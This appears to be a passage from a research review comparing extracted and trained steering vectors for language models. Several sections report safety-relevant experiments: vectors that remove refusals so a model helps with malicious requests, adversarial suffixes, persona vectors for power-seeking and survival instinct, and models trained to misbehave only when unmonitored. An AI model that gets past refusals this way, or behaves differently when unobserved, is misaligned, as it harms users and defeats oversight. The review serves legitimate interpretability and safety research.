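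### What averaging cannot remove

The formula describes how fast the vector approaches $\mu$, but $\mu$ itself may point in the wrong direction. Suppose that in two datasets, a concept shifts the activations by a distance of 10 and individual pairs scatter around their mean by 50. In the second dataset, the positive examples also share an unrelated trait, such as a cheerful tone, which shifts the activations by 5 in a perpendicular direction. The table gives the vector's expected length for the first dataset and its approximate cosine similarity with the concept's direction for both.

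| Pairs | Length, no shared trait | Cosine, no shared trait | Cosine, shared trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A hundred clean pairs give as good a direction as 10,000 pairs with the cheerful tone. With ten pairs, the two datasets give almost indistinguishable results because the noise is much larger than the bias. The bias matters only when there are enough examples to reduce the noise.

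Checking whether the vector has stopped changing can't reveal bias from skewed data, since a biased vector also converges. The skewed AxBench data of Xenos and colleagues had as many examples as the natural mix, but the resulting vector scored about half as high.

Balancing the data removes some shared traits but not every problem they cause. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, extracted mean-difference vectors for 40 datasets of two-option questions. They randomised whether "A" or "B" (and "Yes" or "No") stood for the target behaviour, so these labels should cancel in the average. The vectors still steered better when the target answer had a particular letter or word, which differed between datasets. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Tan and colleagues suggest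 small or poor datasets may explain some of the failures, but they did not test this by adding data.

The remedy is to match the pairs on everything except the behaviour. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of personality traits, the researchers wrote 200 sentence pairs per trait and reported matching them for length, topic and syntax. *Curveball Steering* (2026) instead used an automated pipeline in which a language model wrote 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per dataset, compared with 200 to 300 examples in the older sets, to study the geometry of the activations. We expect most of those conversations to be unnecessary for a plain mean difference, and averaging would not remove any habit of the model that wrote them.

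### How fast real vectors settle

The best data on the direction itself come from Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which used 36 datasets of two-option questions and activations from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B chat. For each dataset, Braun compared vectors made from 15 to 150 random pairs with a reference vector made from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

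The clean dataset in the table above would score 0.92 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150 on Braun's test. If the simple model holds, real pairs for most of the behaviours Braun tested therefore scatter by up to about five times the length of their mean. Braun's subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises the similarity a little. In our example, the similarity at 100 pairs is 0.92 on Braun's test and 0.89 with the true mean.

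The datasets differed a lot in how fast they settled. Besides settling faster, behaviours that are easier to steer have higher directional agreement, meaning that the individual differences $d_i$ point in directions closer to the final vector. These two findings are nearly the same fact, because both depend on the ratio $r = \sigma/\lVert\mu\rVert$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise is almost perpendicular to $\mu$, so

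$$\cos(v_N, \mu) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/N}}$$

and directional agreement is simply this formula at $N = 1$.

A small pilot can therefore predict how many pairs a behaviour needs. If single differences have an average cosine of 0.4 with a vector made from other pairs, $r^2$ is about 5, and some 23 pairs should bring the cosine to 0.9. At an agreement of 0.2 the number is about 100, and at 0.1 it is about 420. (A pilot vector is itself noisy, so it will understate the agreement and overstate the need.)

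A vector can steer well without reaching a cosine of 0.9, though. Braun extracted vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples before the question. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

### How well small-sample vectors steer

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, made mean-difference vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from the same family of two-option questions. They measured how much more often the steered model chose the answer that matched the behaviour. Vectors made from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training data performed almost identically. The smallest of those sets had 160 examples, so they also tested smaller sizes, following the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). The results began to converge beyond 100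 examples.

This result is an average, and steering effects varied widely between behaviours, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points at the peak. A behaviour with scattered differences may need far more than 100 pairs without changing the average much.

Hao and colleagues also measured damage at a steering factor of 2 as the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Negative numbers are losses relative to the unsteered model, in percent.

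| Examples | Change for Llama 3 8B | Change for Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | −9.0 |
| 8 | 3.3 | −12.4 |
| 13 | 3.6 | −9.3 |
| 21 | 2.1 | −13.8 |
| 34 | 3.4 | −8.4 |
| 55 | 3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | 3.7 | −8.4 |

They conclude that using more examples reduces the damage, and they single out 89 examples for the small model and 55 for the large one. But as we read the table, nearly all the improvement comes by the fifth example, and the rest looks like noise. The small gains for the 8B model are probably noise too, since they used only 285 MMLU questions.

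Some of the damage at one or two examples may come from the vector's length rather than its direction. Noise makes a vector longer. In the first table, the one-pair vector is 4.6 times as long as the 100-pair vector, so at the same factor it pushes 4.6 times as hard, mostly in irrelevant directions. If Hao and colleagues had scaled all their vectors to the same length, the curve might have been flatter.

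The same effect complicates a finding by Bas and Novak (2025), who tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They varied the number of contrastive examples used to compute each vector and tried steering factors from 1 to 10. Vectors from small sets worked best at low factors, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the factor rose and ruined the text only at higher factors. They plot this result for one behaviour, a vegan persona. The raw difference between the two averages also shrank as they added examples, and they took the improvement as a sign that a vector's stability matters more than its size.

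Larger sets allow higher factors partly because they give shorter vectors. In our example, a factor of 3 on the 10-pair vector gives a push of about 56, and the 100-pair vector needs a factor of 5 for the same push. The rest of the increase is a real improvement, because a larger part of the push goes towards the behaviour, so a push of the same length should produce more of the behaviour for the same damage. We can't tell from Bas and Novak's plot how much each effect contributes.

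The number of examples can also mislead. Their standard recipe uses 200 examples per behaviour, but these come from five prompts that ask for the behaviour and five that discourage it, each combined with 20 questions. Adding more questions would average out the quirks of the questions but not those of the ten prompts.

Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between the raw separation of positive and negative examples and how well a behaviour steered (−0.045 across the 50 behaviours). But Braun found that separation does predict steering when the gap between the two groups along the vector is divided by their spread. This difference makes sense to us, because widely scattered groups give a noisy vector even when the gap between them is large, and the raw gap ignores the scatter.

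One result on a very different task fits the general picture. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after pruning, which deletes many of a model's weights to save computation. On a coding test, one such model finished 34.2% of its answers without steering, and between 52.9% and 57.6% with steering vectors from 50 samples per class, 100 samples per class or the full set.

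### The origin of "80 to 100 pairs"

Ostermann and colleagues rate the data efficiency of difference-based steering as good. They write that a property needs approximately 80 to 100 contrastive pairs, after which performance levels off, and attribute this claim to Tan and colleagues.

That attribution looks like a mistake. Tan and colleagues set aside a fixed 40% of each dataset for extraction and report no sweep over the number of pairs. The numbers match those of Hao and colleagues, who put the point of diminishing returns at around 80 samples in their abstract and around 100 in their introduction. Both figures are read off a curve rather than measured directly, because the nearest sizes in their Fibonacci sweep are 55, 89 and 144.

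We think the number is a reasonable default for mean-difference vectors on two-option questions, averaged over behaviours, which is the setting Hao and colleagues tested. Braun's data on direction support the same range. Fewer examples can be enough, since 50 samples per class worked for the pruned reasoning models and some behaviours settle much sooner. The number doesn't apply to trained vectors, which neither Hao's study nor Braun's included.

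### Trained vectors and the amount of data

No such formula exists for a gradient-trained vector, because it isn't an average. Training gets a prediction error from every token of an answer, so longer answers provide more data, whereas a mean-difference vector gets one activation difference from each pair. If each of AxBench's 72 positive answers is 128 tokens long, they supply about 9,200 predictions to fit the 2,304 numbers of a Gemma-2-2B vector. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the effective number of predictions is smaller, but this may be part of why 72 answers were enough for the plain trained vector to reach an average steering score of 0.650.

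One answer contains far fewer predictions than the vector has numbers to fit, so many different vectors will fit the answer perfectly, some by memorising it. Subramani and colleagues trained vectors on single sentences, and these vectors made GPT-2 reproduce exactly those sentences. From this result, we would expect a vector trained on one example to be useless on others.

*Asking Forever* (2026) comes closest to a full curve of performance against sample size for an optimized direction. The researchers optimized an activation feature that makes chat models prolong a conversation, using 10 to 10,000 samples. Performance rose substantially between 100 and 1,000 samples, reaching 76.4% to 99.7% of their baseline. A mean difference seems to need less data, but this task is unusual, and it is unclear how similar the optimization is to ReFT-r1 or RePS.

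Ostermann and colleagues rate the data efficiency of optimized steering as mixed, but their evidence comes from a different method, LoReFT, which edits several directions. They describe LoReFT as needing about as much data as other small fine-tunes, and the tasks were benchmarks such as commonsense reasoning.

A proper comparison would build both kinds of vector from the same nested sets of, say, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 pairs and choose a new steering factor at each size. It would also repeat the small sizes with several random draws, because results there depend most on which pairs are drawn.

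### Training on a single example

In 2025, Dunefsky and Cohan tested steering vectors trained on a single example. They trained each vector on one prompt in one of three ways: to make a target text more probable, to make a target text less probable, or to make one text more probable and another less probable. They then applied the vector to many other prompts.

They used one example because contrastive extraction needs examples of the behaviour, and someone who suspects a model of rare misbehaviour may have none.

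One test used models that other researchers had trained to choose a harmful option in fictional scenarios, but only when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring them. Dunefsky and Cohan took one of these models and trained each vector on a single scenario in which it behaved well. The best vector had these effects on the test scenarios:

| Scenario | Vector | Share of choices that changed |
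|---|---|---|
| Model behaves well | Added | 93.4% |
| Model behaves badly | Subtracted | 83.4% |
| Model behaves well | Subtracted | 1.1% |
| Model behaves badly | Added | 15.9% |

The first two rows show the intended effects and the last two the unwanted ones. This vector worked almost like a switch. How well the other vectors worked depended on the scenario they came from, although the typical longer vector also did well.

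The creators of these models had already tried contrastive activation addition under the same restriction, using only scenarios with good behaviour. Both adding and subtracting their vector made the models choose the harmful option, so it didn't isolate the behaviour. This is the clearest case we know of in which training succeeded and extraction failed on scarce data. But it is a hard case for extraction by design, because without examples of bad behaviour there is no proper contrast to average. It doesn't show how the two methods would compare on ten good pairs.

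The second test measured how often a vector stopped a chat model from refusing requests it would normally refuse. On Gemma-2-2B, Dunefsky and Cohan trained 24 vectors with the same settings. The best succeeded on 96.9% of the test requests, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. On Llama 3.1 8B, they trained one vector and adjusted it based on its effect on a handful of validation requests. It succeeded on 93.1% of the test requests.

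If one vector in eight is good, someone who trains each vector on one random example needs eight attempts on average, and 18 to be 90% sure of getting at least one good vector. Testing each vector also takes a few prompts. The total is then perhaps a few dozen prompts, most of which need no written answer. That is still fewer than 100 matched pairs, but the gap is smaller than the one between one example and 100 pairs.

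A third test included a mean-difference vector on equal terms. When a reply by Gemma-2-2B begins with a false fact about someone, the model usually goes on to retract it. All the vectors, trained and extracted, removed the phrases of retraction, but the model then switched to true facts without comment. Dunefsky and Cohan measured how odd the resulting text was by calculating how improbable it was under the base version of the model. Some vectors trained on one example produced less odd text than the mean difference did. We give this ranking little weight because neither kind of vector made the model stick to the false fact.

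For extraction, a single pair seems to be enough only for simple targets, such as Turner and colleagues' wedding vector. Hao and colleagues' vectors from one pair of sentences describing a behaviour, such as seeking control and deferring to humans, did poorly on the two-option questions. Those sentences also differ from the test questions in style, so the failure isn't purely due to sample size.

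### The cost of making a vector

Extraction takes less computation than training, and the amount for each can be estimated from the settings in the earlier sections. As a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass. The last column gives the total computation in forward passes on one text.

| Vector | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
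|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, 72 pairs | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| Trained on one example, 100 steps | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Plain trained vector, 72 answers, six sweeps | 432 | 432 | 1,296 |
| RePS, 72 pairs, 18 sweeps | 5,184 | 5,184 | 15,552 |

We assumed the 100 steps in the second row. The plain trained vector takes nine times as much compute as the mean difference, and RePS takes 108 times as much. The true gap is somewhat larger, because extraction can stop at the layer where it reads the activations. Ostermann and colleagues make the same comparison qualitatively, saying that difference-based steering takes a forward pass while optimized steering takes gradient training comparable to a small fine-tune.

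These differences matter little for one behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues took 5 to 8 minutes to train a RePS vector. At that rate, training vectors for 10,000 concepts one after another would take 35 to 56 days, so the mean difference has a real advantage for a set that large.

Choosing the steering factor can take longer than extracting the vector. AxBench's procedure generates 70 answers per concept, up to 8,960 tokens in total, and a judge rates each answer three times. If the 144 training texts are also 128 tokens long, the model reads about 18,400 tokens to extract the vector, so generating the answers adds nearly half as much computation. It also takes more time per token, because a model reads a text in one pass but writes it token by token. The judge's 210 ratings add further time. A trained vector needs the same search, unless training also learns the strength, as in the method of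 Bao and colleagues.

Searching over layers widens the gap. A forward pass yields the activations at every layer, so the passes needed for one mean-difference vector are enough to compute one for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. A trained vector needs a separate training run for each layer. Testing the vectors takes the same amount of work for both methods, and a full search over 26 layers would require 1,820 answers per concept.

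Training also has settings to tune, and the amount of tuning doesn't depend on how many concepts the settings are then used for. Wu, Yu and colleagues made 72 trial runs per method on three development concepts. If each run trained all three vectors, that is 216 extra vectors, or less than half a vector per concept when the settings are used for 500 concepts. Someone who wants to steer a single new behaviour on a new model has to run the whole search for that one behaviour. Tuning could then easily take more computation than everything else together, while the mean difference has almost nothing to tune apart from the layer and the factor.

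Producing the examples can be the largest cost, though measures of computing time leave it out. For topics, a language model can write them for less than a cent per concept. For behaviours such as patience or sycophancy, someone has to check that the two answers in a pair differ in the behaviour and in little else. Hao and colleagues conclude that real applications would need high-quality contrastive data like the evaluation sets they used. Plain training needs only the positive answers, so there is about half as much to write and there are no pairs to match, but the vector may pick up incidental traits of those answers. A prompt needs no examples, though its extra tokens make each request slightly more expensive.

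## Does the advantage of training hold for other behaviours and unfamiliar prompts?

Beyond AxBench's concepts, researchers have compared trained and extracted vectors on personas, truthfulness, hallucination and refusal. The trained vector usually had the stronger effect, but the ranking can depend on the behaviour. For example, BiPO beat mean-difference vectors on personas but lost to them on AxBench. We know of no direct comparison on sycophancy or writing style. The closest is Turner's sycophancy test, where an extracted vector beat fine-tuning a single layer.

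Trained vectors could be better than mean-difference vectors by changing the behaviour more, by doing less damage to everything else, or by continuing to work on prompts unlike the training data. A vector can have any one of these advantages without the others. There is good evidence that trained vectors have a stronger effect, little evidence that they do less damage, and almost none that they generalize more widely.

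### Strength of effect

John Hewitt makes the broadest recent claim for training in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). He writes that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than mean-difference vectors while preserving text quality, and that they avoid effects like crosstalk, in which a vector for one behaviour also changes another. He cites the BiPO paper, the RePS paper and his companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, which describes his tasks and evaluations in detail.

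One of the companion note's tasks was positive sentiment, which Hewitt later replaced with negative sentiment because ordinary answers already lean positive. If 80% of unsteered answers already count as positive, even a perfect vector can gain only 20 percentage points, which leaves little room for a good vector to score higher than a mediocre one.

Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* compares contrastive activation addition (CAA, the mean difference usually taken at answer letters) with an optimized method called MELBO on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations of advanced AI risks. MELBO searches for a vector of fixed length that, when added at one layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. It doesn't train on examples of the behaviour.

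Ayyub and Strand also tested Power Steering, an approximation that needs less compute. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each number at a later layer changes when each number at an earlier layer changes slightly. Suppose each layer has two numbers, and a small push of $(a, b)$ at the earlier layer moves the later layer by $(4a, 0.5b)$. A push of length 1 along $(1, 0)$ moves the later layer by 4, the most possible for a push of that length. A push of length 1 along a mean difference that points in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves it by only about 2.4. Power Steering finds the most effective directions in roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

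Ayyub and Strand report stronger in-class effects (effects on the same kind of question) from MELBO and Power Steering. Some of the advantage of trained vectors may therefore come from finding directions to which later layers are sensitive, which is possible without training on answers. But this sensitivity doesn't show which behaviour a direction produces, so someone has to try the resulting vectors and keep the useful ones.

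### BiPO against contrastive activation addition, 2024

In 2024, Cao and colleagues compared BiPO with two ways of extracting a vector, CAA and Freeform. Freeform averages the activation differences between pairs of free-text prompts. Each method steered a single layer. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, and results on Mistral-7B-Instruct were similar.

The tests covered four personas from Anthropic's model-written evaluations: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct, and willingness to become less helpful, harmless and honest. GPT-4 rated open-ended answers from 1 to 4 by how strongly they showed the behaviour. BiPO gave a wider range of ratings than both extraction methods on all four personas and both models.

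On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, the extracted vectors barely changed the model's accuracy, while BiPO improved it substantially. The hallucination test used questions with invented premises, such as whether NATO is a multinational rock band. Adding the BiPO vector made the model agree and describe the band's powerful music, while subtracting it made the model explain what NATO is. The extracted vectors gave little control over this behaviour.

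The gap between the two kinds of vector was largest for refusal. Cao and colleagues added each vector to try to make the model help with malicious requests. In a separate test, they subtracted it to defend the model against requests with an adversarial suffix, which is text optimized to get past the model's refusals. The table shows the share of requests the model helped with.

| Vector | Malicious requests, vector added | Requests with adversarial suffix, vector subtracted |
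|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16% |
| CAA | 0% | 16% |
| Freeform | 0% | 3% |
| BiPO | 73% | 0% |

Cao and colleagues blame the extraction data for the failures in the first column. In nearly all the training pairs, the model went on to refuse even after the researchers forced the compliant answer into its reply. The "compliant" activations therefore came from a model that was about to refuse. Im and Li saw a similar failure on the same model, where subtracting a mean-difference vector barely reduced refusals.

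BiPO and CAA differ in their data as well as their method, because BiPO trains on full answers and CAA reads the activation at a single letter. Freeform is therefore a fairer comparison for BiPO. In the defence test, Freeform cut the success rate from 16% to 3% without any training, so the choice of text accounted for most of the gap between BiPO and CAA there. Freeform had no effect in the attack test, so the choice of text can't explain all of BiPO's advantage.

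BiPO later failed on AxBench, so these results are limited evidence about training in general. Persona questions may suit its loss, which measures gains against the unsteered model, better than AxBench's concepts do. A method that outperforms others on some behaviours therefore still needs to be tested on new ones.

### Side effects

Cao and colleagues used the general-knowledge test MMLU to check whether steering damaged the model. They drew 30 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and ran the model with each persona vector at multipliers of +1 and −1. The unsteered model got 45.9% right, and the eight steered runs got between 45.4% and 46.0%. With 1,710 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.2 percentage points, so these differences are too small to show a loss.

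This is reassuring only at that strength. The most power-seeking answer they print came at a multiplier of 2. Bao and colleagues found that trained vectors ruined their models' arithmetic at strengths that suit AxBench. Neither test included a mean-difference vector. Hao and colleagues measured losses on MMLU from mean-difference vectors, but they used Llama 3 and their own steering factor, so we can't use their results to settle the comparison either.

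AxBench offers partial evidence, because its overall score counts fluency and instruction-following as well as the concept. A trained vector that scores more than twice as high as the mean difference must have a better trade-off between expressing the concept and preserving fluency and instruction-following. The score doesn't measure lost knowledge, wrong arithmetic or changes in other behaviours.

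Training does have one structural advantage here, because the loss can include a penalty for side effects. Hewitt trained his vectors on likelihood with a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In a common form, such a loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\log p_v(y \mid x) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_v)$$

where $p$ is the unsteered model, $p_v$ is the model with the vector added and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose only two next tokens are possible and the unsteered model gives them 90% and 10%. If steering leaves these probabilities alone, the divergence is zero. If steering makes them 50% each, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The penalty therefore discourages changes that the target answers don't require. A mean difference has no such term, so the only way to limit its damage afterwards is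 to edit the vector or weaken it. How much a penalty helps must depend on which texts it covers, since it can't protect arithmetic if no arithmetic appears in them.

Crosstalk is harder to judge. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues added two BiPO vectors together and rated the answers for each behaviour separately. The table gives the average ratings on the 1-to-4 scale, with all vectors at a multiplier of 1.

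| Behaviour rated | No vector | Its own vector | Both vectors | The other vector in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 | Wealth-seeking |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 | Power-seeking |
| Willingness to become less helpful, harmless and honest | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 | Hallucination |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 | Willingness to become less helpful, harmless and honest |

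Adding the hallucination vector raised the rating for becoming less helpful, harmless and honest by a further 0.32, after that behaviour's own vector had raised it by only 0.12. Cao and colleagues present the combined effect as synergy, since both behaviours persist and grow stronger. But if each vector affected only its own behaviour, adding the other one wouldn't change the rating. Either the hallucination vector also affects the other behaviour, or the longer combined vector strengthens whatever the model is already doing. Both would count as a side effect for someone who wanted only hallucination.

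Power-seeking and wealth-seeking are related, so some overlap is unsurprising. Cao and colleagues didn't run the same test on mean-difference vectors, which may overlap just as much or more. In his note, Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. He constructed this case deliberately, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident. His claim that gradient descent avoids crosstalk depends mainly on his companion note, because neither the AxBench scores nor the BiPO results compare trained and mean-difference vectors for crosstalk.

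### Variation from input to input

An average effect can hide many inputs on which a vector does nothing or does the opposite of what its maker wanted. Tan and colleagues measured this for mean-difference vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat. Their 40 sets of two-option questions included personas, sycophancy, TruthfulQA and AI risks. They first looked at the logit difference, the score that the model gives the letter or word of the target answer minus the score that it gives the alternative:

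$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-) = \ln\frac{p(y_+)}{p(y_-)}$$

They computed it at seven multipliers $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line is the vector's steerability. Because the multipliers are symmetric around zero, it equals $\sum \lambda m / \sum \lambda^2$. A made-up input might give these values:

| Multiplier | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
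|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The sums are 6.4 and 7, so the steerability is about 0.91. Raising the multiplier by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by $e^{0.91}$, or about 2.5. A slope of zero means the vector has no consistent effect, and a negative slope means it pushes the wrong way.

For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely across inputs and some were negative. For some behaviours that were easy to steer on average, the slopes clustered around a single value. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the slopes more often formed two clusters, with one group of inputs responding quite differently from the other.

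A vector could have a slope of 0.5 on every question in one dataset, while in another its slope is 1.5 on half the questions and −0.5 on the other half. The average slope is 0.5 in both, but in the second dataset the vector steers half the questions in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues found datasets like the second, where steering went the wrong way on nearly half of inputs. A larger multiplier won't fix this, because it pushes those inputs further in the wrong direction.

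They also tested changes of prompt. They inserted text that asked for more or less of the behaviour, either as the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or at the start of the user's message. They then extracted a vector under one kind of prompt and used it under another. Their measure, relative steerability, divides the vector's slope by the slope of a vector extracted under the new prompt itself:

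$$s_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

Here $v_A$ comes from prompt setting $A$, $v_B$ comes from setting $B$, and $D_B$ is the set of questions in setting $B$. If $v_A$ has a slope of 0.6 on $D_B$ and $v_B$ has a slope of 0.8, the ratio is 0.75. The ratio doesn't show whether either vector steers well, since slopes of 0.06 and 0.08 also give 0.75.

The vectors transferred reasonably well overall, but they usually worked less well under a new prompt and were brittle for several behaviours. Transfer was better when the model already behaved similarly under the two prompts. This is a problem in practice because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviours they don't normally show.

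Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, so Tan and colleagues attribute steerability mostly to the dataset. These results come from one-letter or one-word answers, with the vector added only at the last token, and could be different for long answers.

### Predicting failures of extraction

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes many behaviours that CAA can't steer even after a search over layers and strengths, so poor tuning doesn't seem to explain all the failures. Two properties of the training activations can indicate such failures before anyone generates a steered answer: how well the differences within pairs agree with each other, and how well the positive and negative activations separate along the mean-difference direction.

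Agreement matters because steering adds the same vector for every input. The table shows three made-up datasets with two-dimensional activations. The last column gives the distance from a negative activation to its positive partner before and after adding the mean difference once.

| Differences within pairs | Mean difference | Average cosine with the mean | Distance to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
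| Half (2, 1), half (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 2.24 → 1.00 |
| Half (1, 3), half (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 3.16 → 3.00 |
| 60% (2, 0), 40% (−2, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.20 | 2.00 → 1.60 for 60%, 2.00 → 2.40 for 40% |

When agreement is high, the vector closes more than half the distance to the partner activation. In the middle row it closes about 5%, and in the last row it moves two in five inputs the wrong way. More examples wouldn't improve these results, because the table already assumes exact averages. Opposed differences, as in the last row, could produce results like those of Tan and colleagues. But their badly steered inputs may not have opposed differences, because the distance to a partner activation doesn't fully determine what the model writes.

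For separation, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, place the activations on a line through the two class means, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. If $s = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ is the mean difference and $\mu$ is the midpoint, a point on the line is

$$\mu + \frac{\kappa}{2}\, s$$

so $\kappa = -1$ is the average negative activation and $\kappa = 1$ the average positive one. Any activation $h$ has a position on this line, which follows from projecting it:

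$$\kappa(h) = \frac{2\,(h - \mu)\cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}$$

Adding the vector once moves every activation by 2 on this scale, whatever the vector's length. The size of this move matters relative to the spread within each class. If the standard deviation within a class is 0.5, the move is 4 standard deviations, and with normally distributed classes only about 2% of activations lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, the move is 1 standard deviation, and about 31% lie on the wrong side. In the second case, adding the vector moves an activation no further than the typical difference between two texts of the same class, so a weak effect on the output isn't surprising.

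Both properties predicted how well steering worked in Braun's experiments, which kept the method the same and varied the behaviour. They don't reliably predict which method will steer better, because a probe can separate the classes almost perfectly and still steer poorly, as it did in Wu, Arora and colleagues' tests. Training may also work for a behaviour where the properties predict that an extracted vector will steer poorly. A trained vector also adds the same shift to every input, but it is trained to change the model's answers, so it doesn't have to move each activation close to the one it is paired with.

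### Trained vectors on the same tests

Tan and colleagues' test measures a slope for each input and changes the prompt, and we know of no study that repeats it on trained vectors. The AxBench scores allow a cruder comparison of reliability. An answer that fails on none of the three scales scores between 1 and 2, so each method's average score puts bounds on the share of its answers that failed on at least one.

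| Setting | RePS, share of failed answers | Mean difference, share of failed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 24–62% | 70–85% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 39–70% | 82–91% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 11–55% | 68–84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 38–69% | 84–92% |

The ranges don't overlap in any setting, so RePS vectors failed less often even under the least favourable assumption. The test instructions differed from the training instructions, so this is some evidence of better transfer between ordinary requests. However, AxBench ratings can't go below zero, so they can't distinguish a vector that does nothing from one that pushes the model away from a concept, as Tan and colleagues found some vectors do.

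Larger changes in the prompt do weaken trained vectors. The likelihood vectors that Bao and colleagues added at every token scored about a fifth lower on long mathematics prompts than on ordinary requests. The mathematics test used only 50 concepts, so the choice of concepts may explain part of the drop. Without mean-difference results on the same prompts, we cannot tell which method's scores drop more.

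Trained vectors can also keep working when the model or the language of the prompts changes. Cao and colleagues trained persona vectors on Llama-2-7B-chat, using only English preference data, and added them to two other models descended from Llama 2. The vectors steered both Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on conversations that users shared, and Llama2-Chinese-7B-Chat, a LoRA fine-tune on Chinese instructions, for which they translated the test questions into Chinese. Dunefsky and Cohan's vectors, each trained on a single example, are further evidence that trained vectors can work beyond their training prompts, though many of their attempts transferred poorly.

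With either method, a vector that steers well on one set of prompts may not steer well on others. If Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that behaviour doesn't determine a unique vector, two vectors may differ only by a component that has no effect on later layers for any of the test prompts. The two would then score identically, leaving no basis in the data for choosing between them. But if a new system prompt makes the later layers respond to that component, the vectors will behave differently. This is our inference from their argument, but it suggests including several kinds of prompt in the training data and holding out at least one kind for testing.

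A fair test of transfer would build a mean-difference vector and a trained vector from the same full-length answers, then measure both on each input under ordinary prompts and under system prompts that oppose the behaviour. It would report the average effect, the share of inputs that move the wrong way, and any drop in performance on an unrelated task, because a vector with a strong average effect can still be unreliable or harm other abilities.

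## How much do the rankings depend on steering strength, layer and judge?

On AxBench, the best trained vectors score at least twice as high as the mean-difference vectors, and we know of no re-test that reverses this ranking. Smaller gaps are less reliable. When two researchers chose SAE features differently, SAE steering went from far below LoRA to about level with it. Comparing two vectors at only one steering strength can also rank them in the wrong order.

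### Comparing methods along a curve

Increasing the steering strength brings more of the concept into an answer, but past some point the answer becomes less fluent and follows the instruction less closely. Each method therefore has a separate result for each strength. The table gives average ratings for two made-up vectors on AxBench's scales from 0 to 2.

| Multiplier | Vector A: concept | Vector A: instruction | Vector B: concept | Vector B: instruction |
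|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

At a multiplier of 2, B seems to steer two and a half times as strongly as A, but it has also lost half of its instruction rating, while A has lost almost none. Plotting the concept rating against the instruction rating, and joining each vector's points into a curve, gives a fairer comparison. At an instruction rating of 1.6, A reaches a concept rating of 1.0 and B only 0.7. At an instruction rating of 1.0, A reaches 1.4 and B 1.0, so A is the better vector at both instruction ratings. Doubling a vector's length moves its points along the curve but doesn't move the curve, so length doesn't distort this comparison, though it may have distorted Im and Li's.

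Two curves can also cross, so one vector may be better for someone who needs every instruction followed and the other for someone who wants the concept expressed however poorly the model follows instructions. AxBench's overall score uses one point from each curve, at the strength with the highest harmonic mean of the three ratings on the selection prompts. Weighting the ratings differently could lead to another point and change the ranking.

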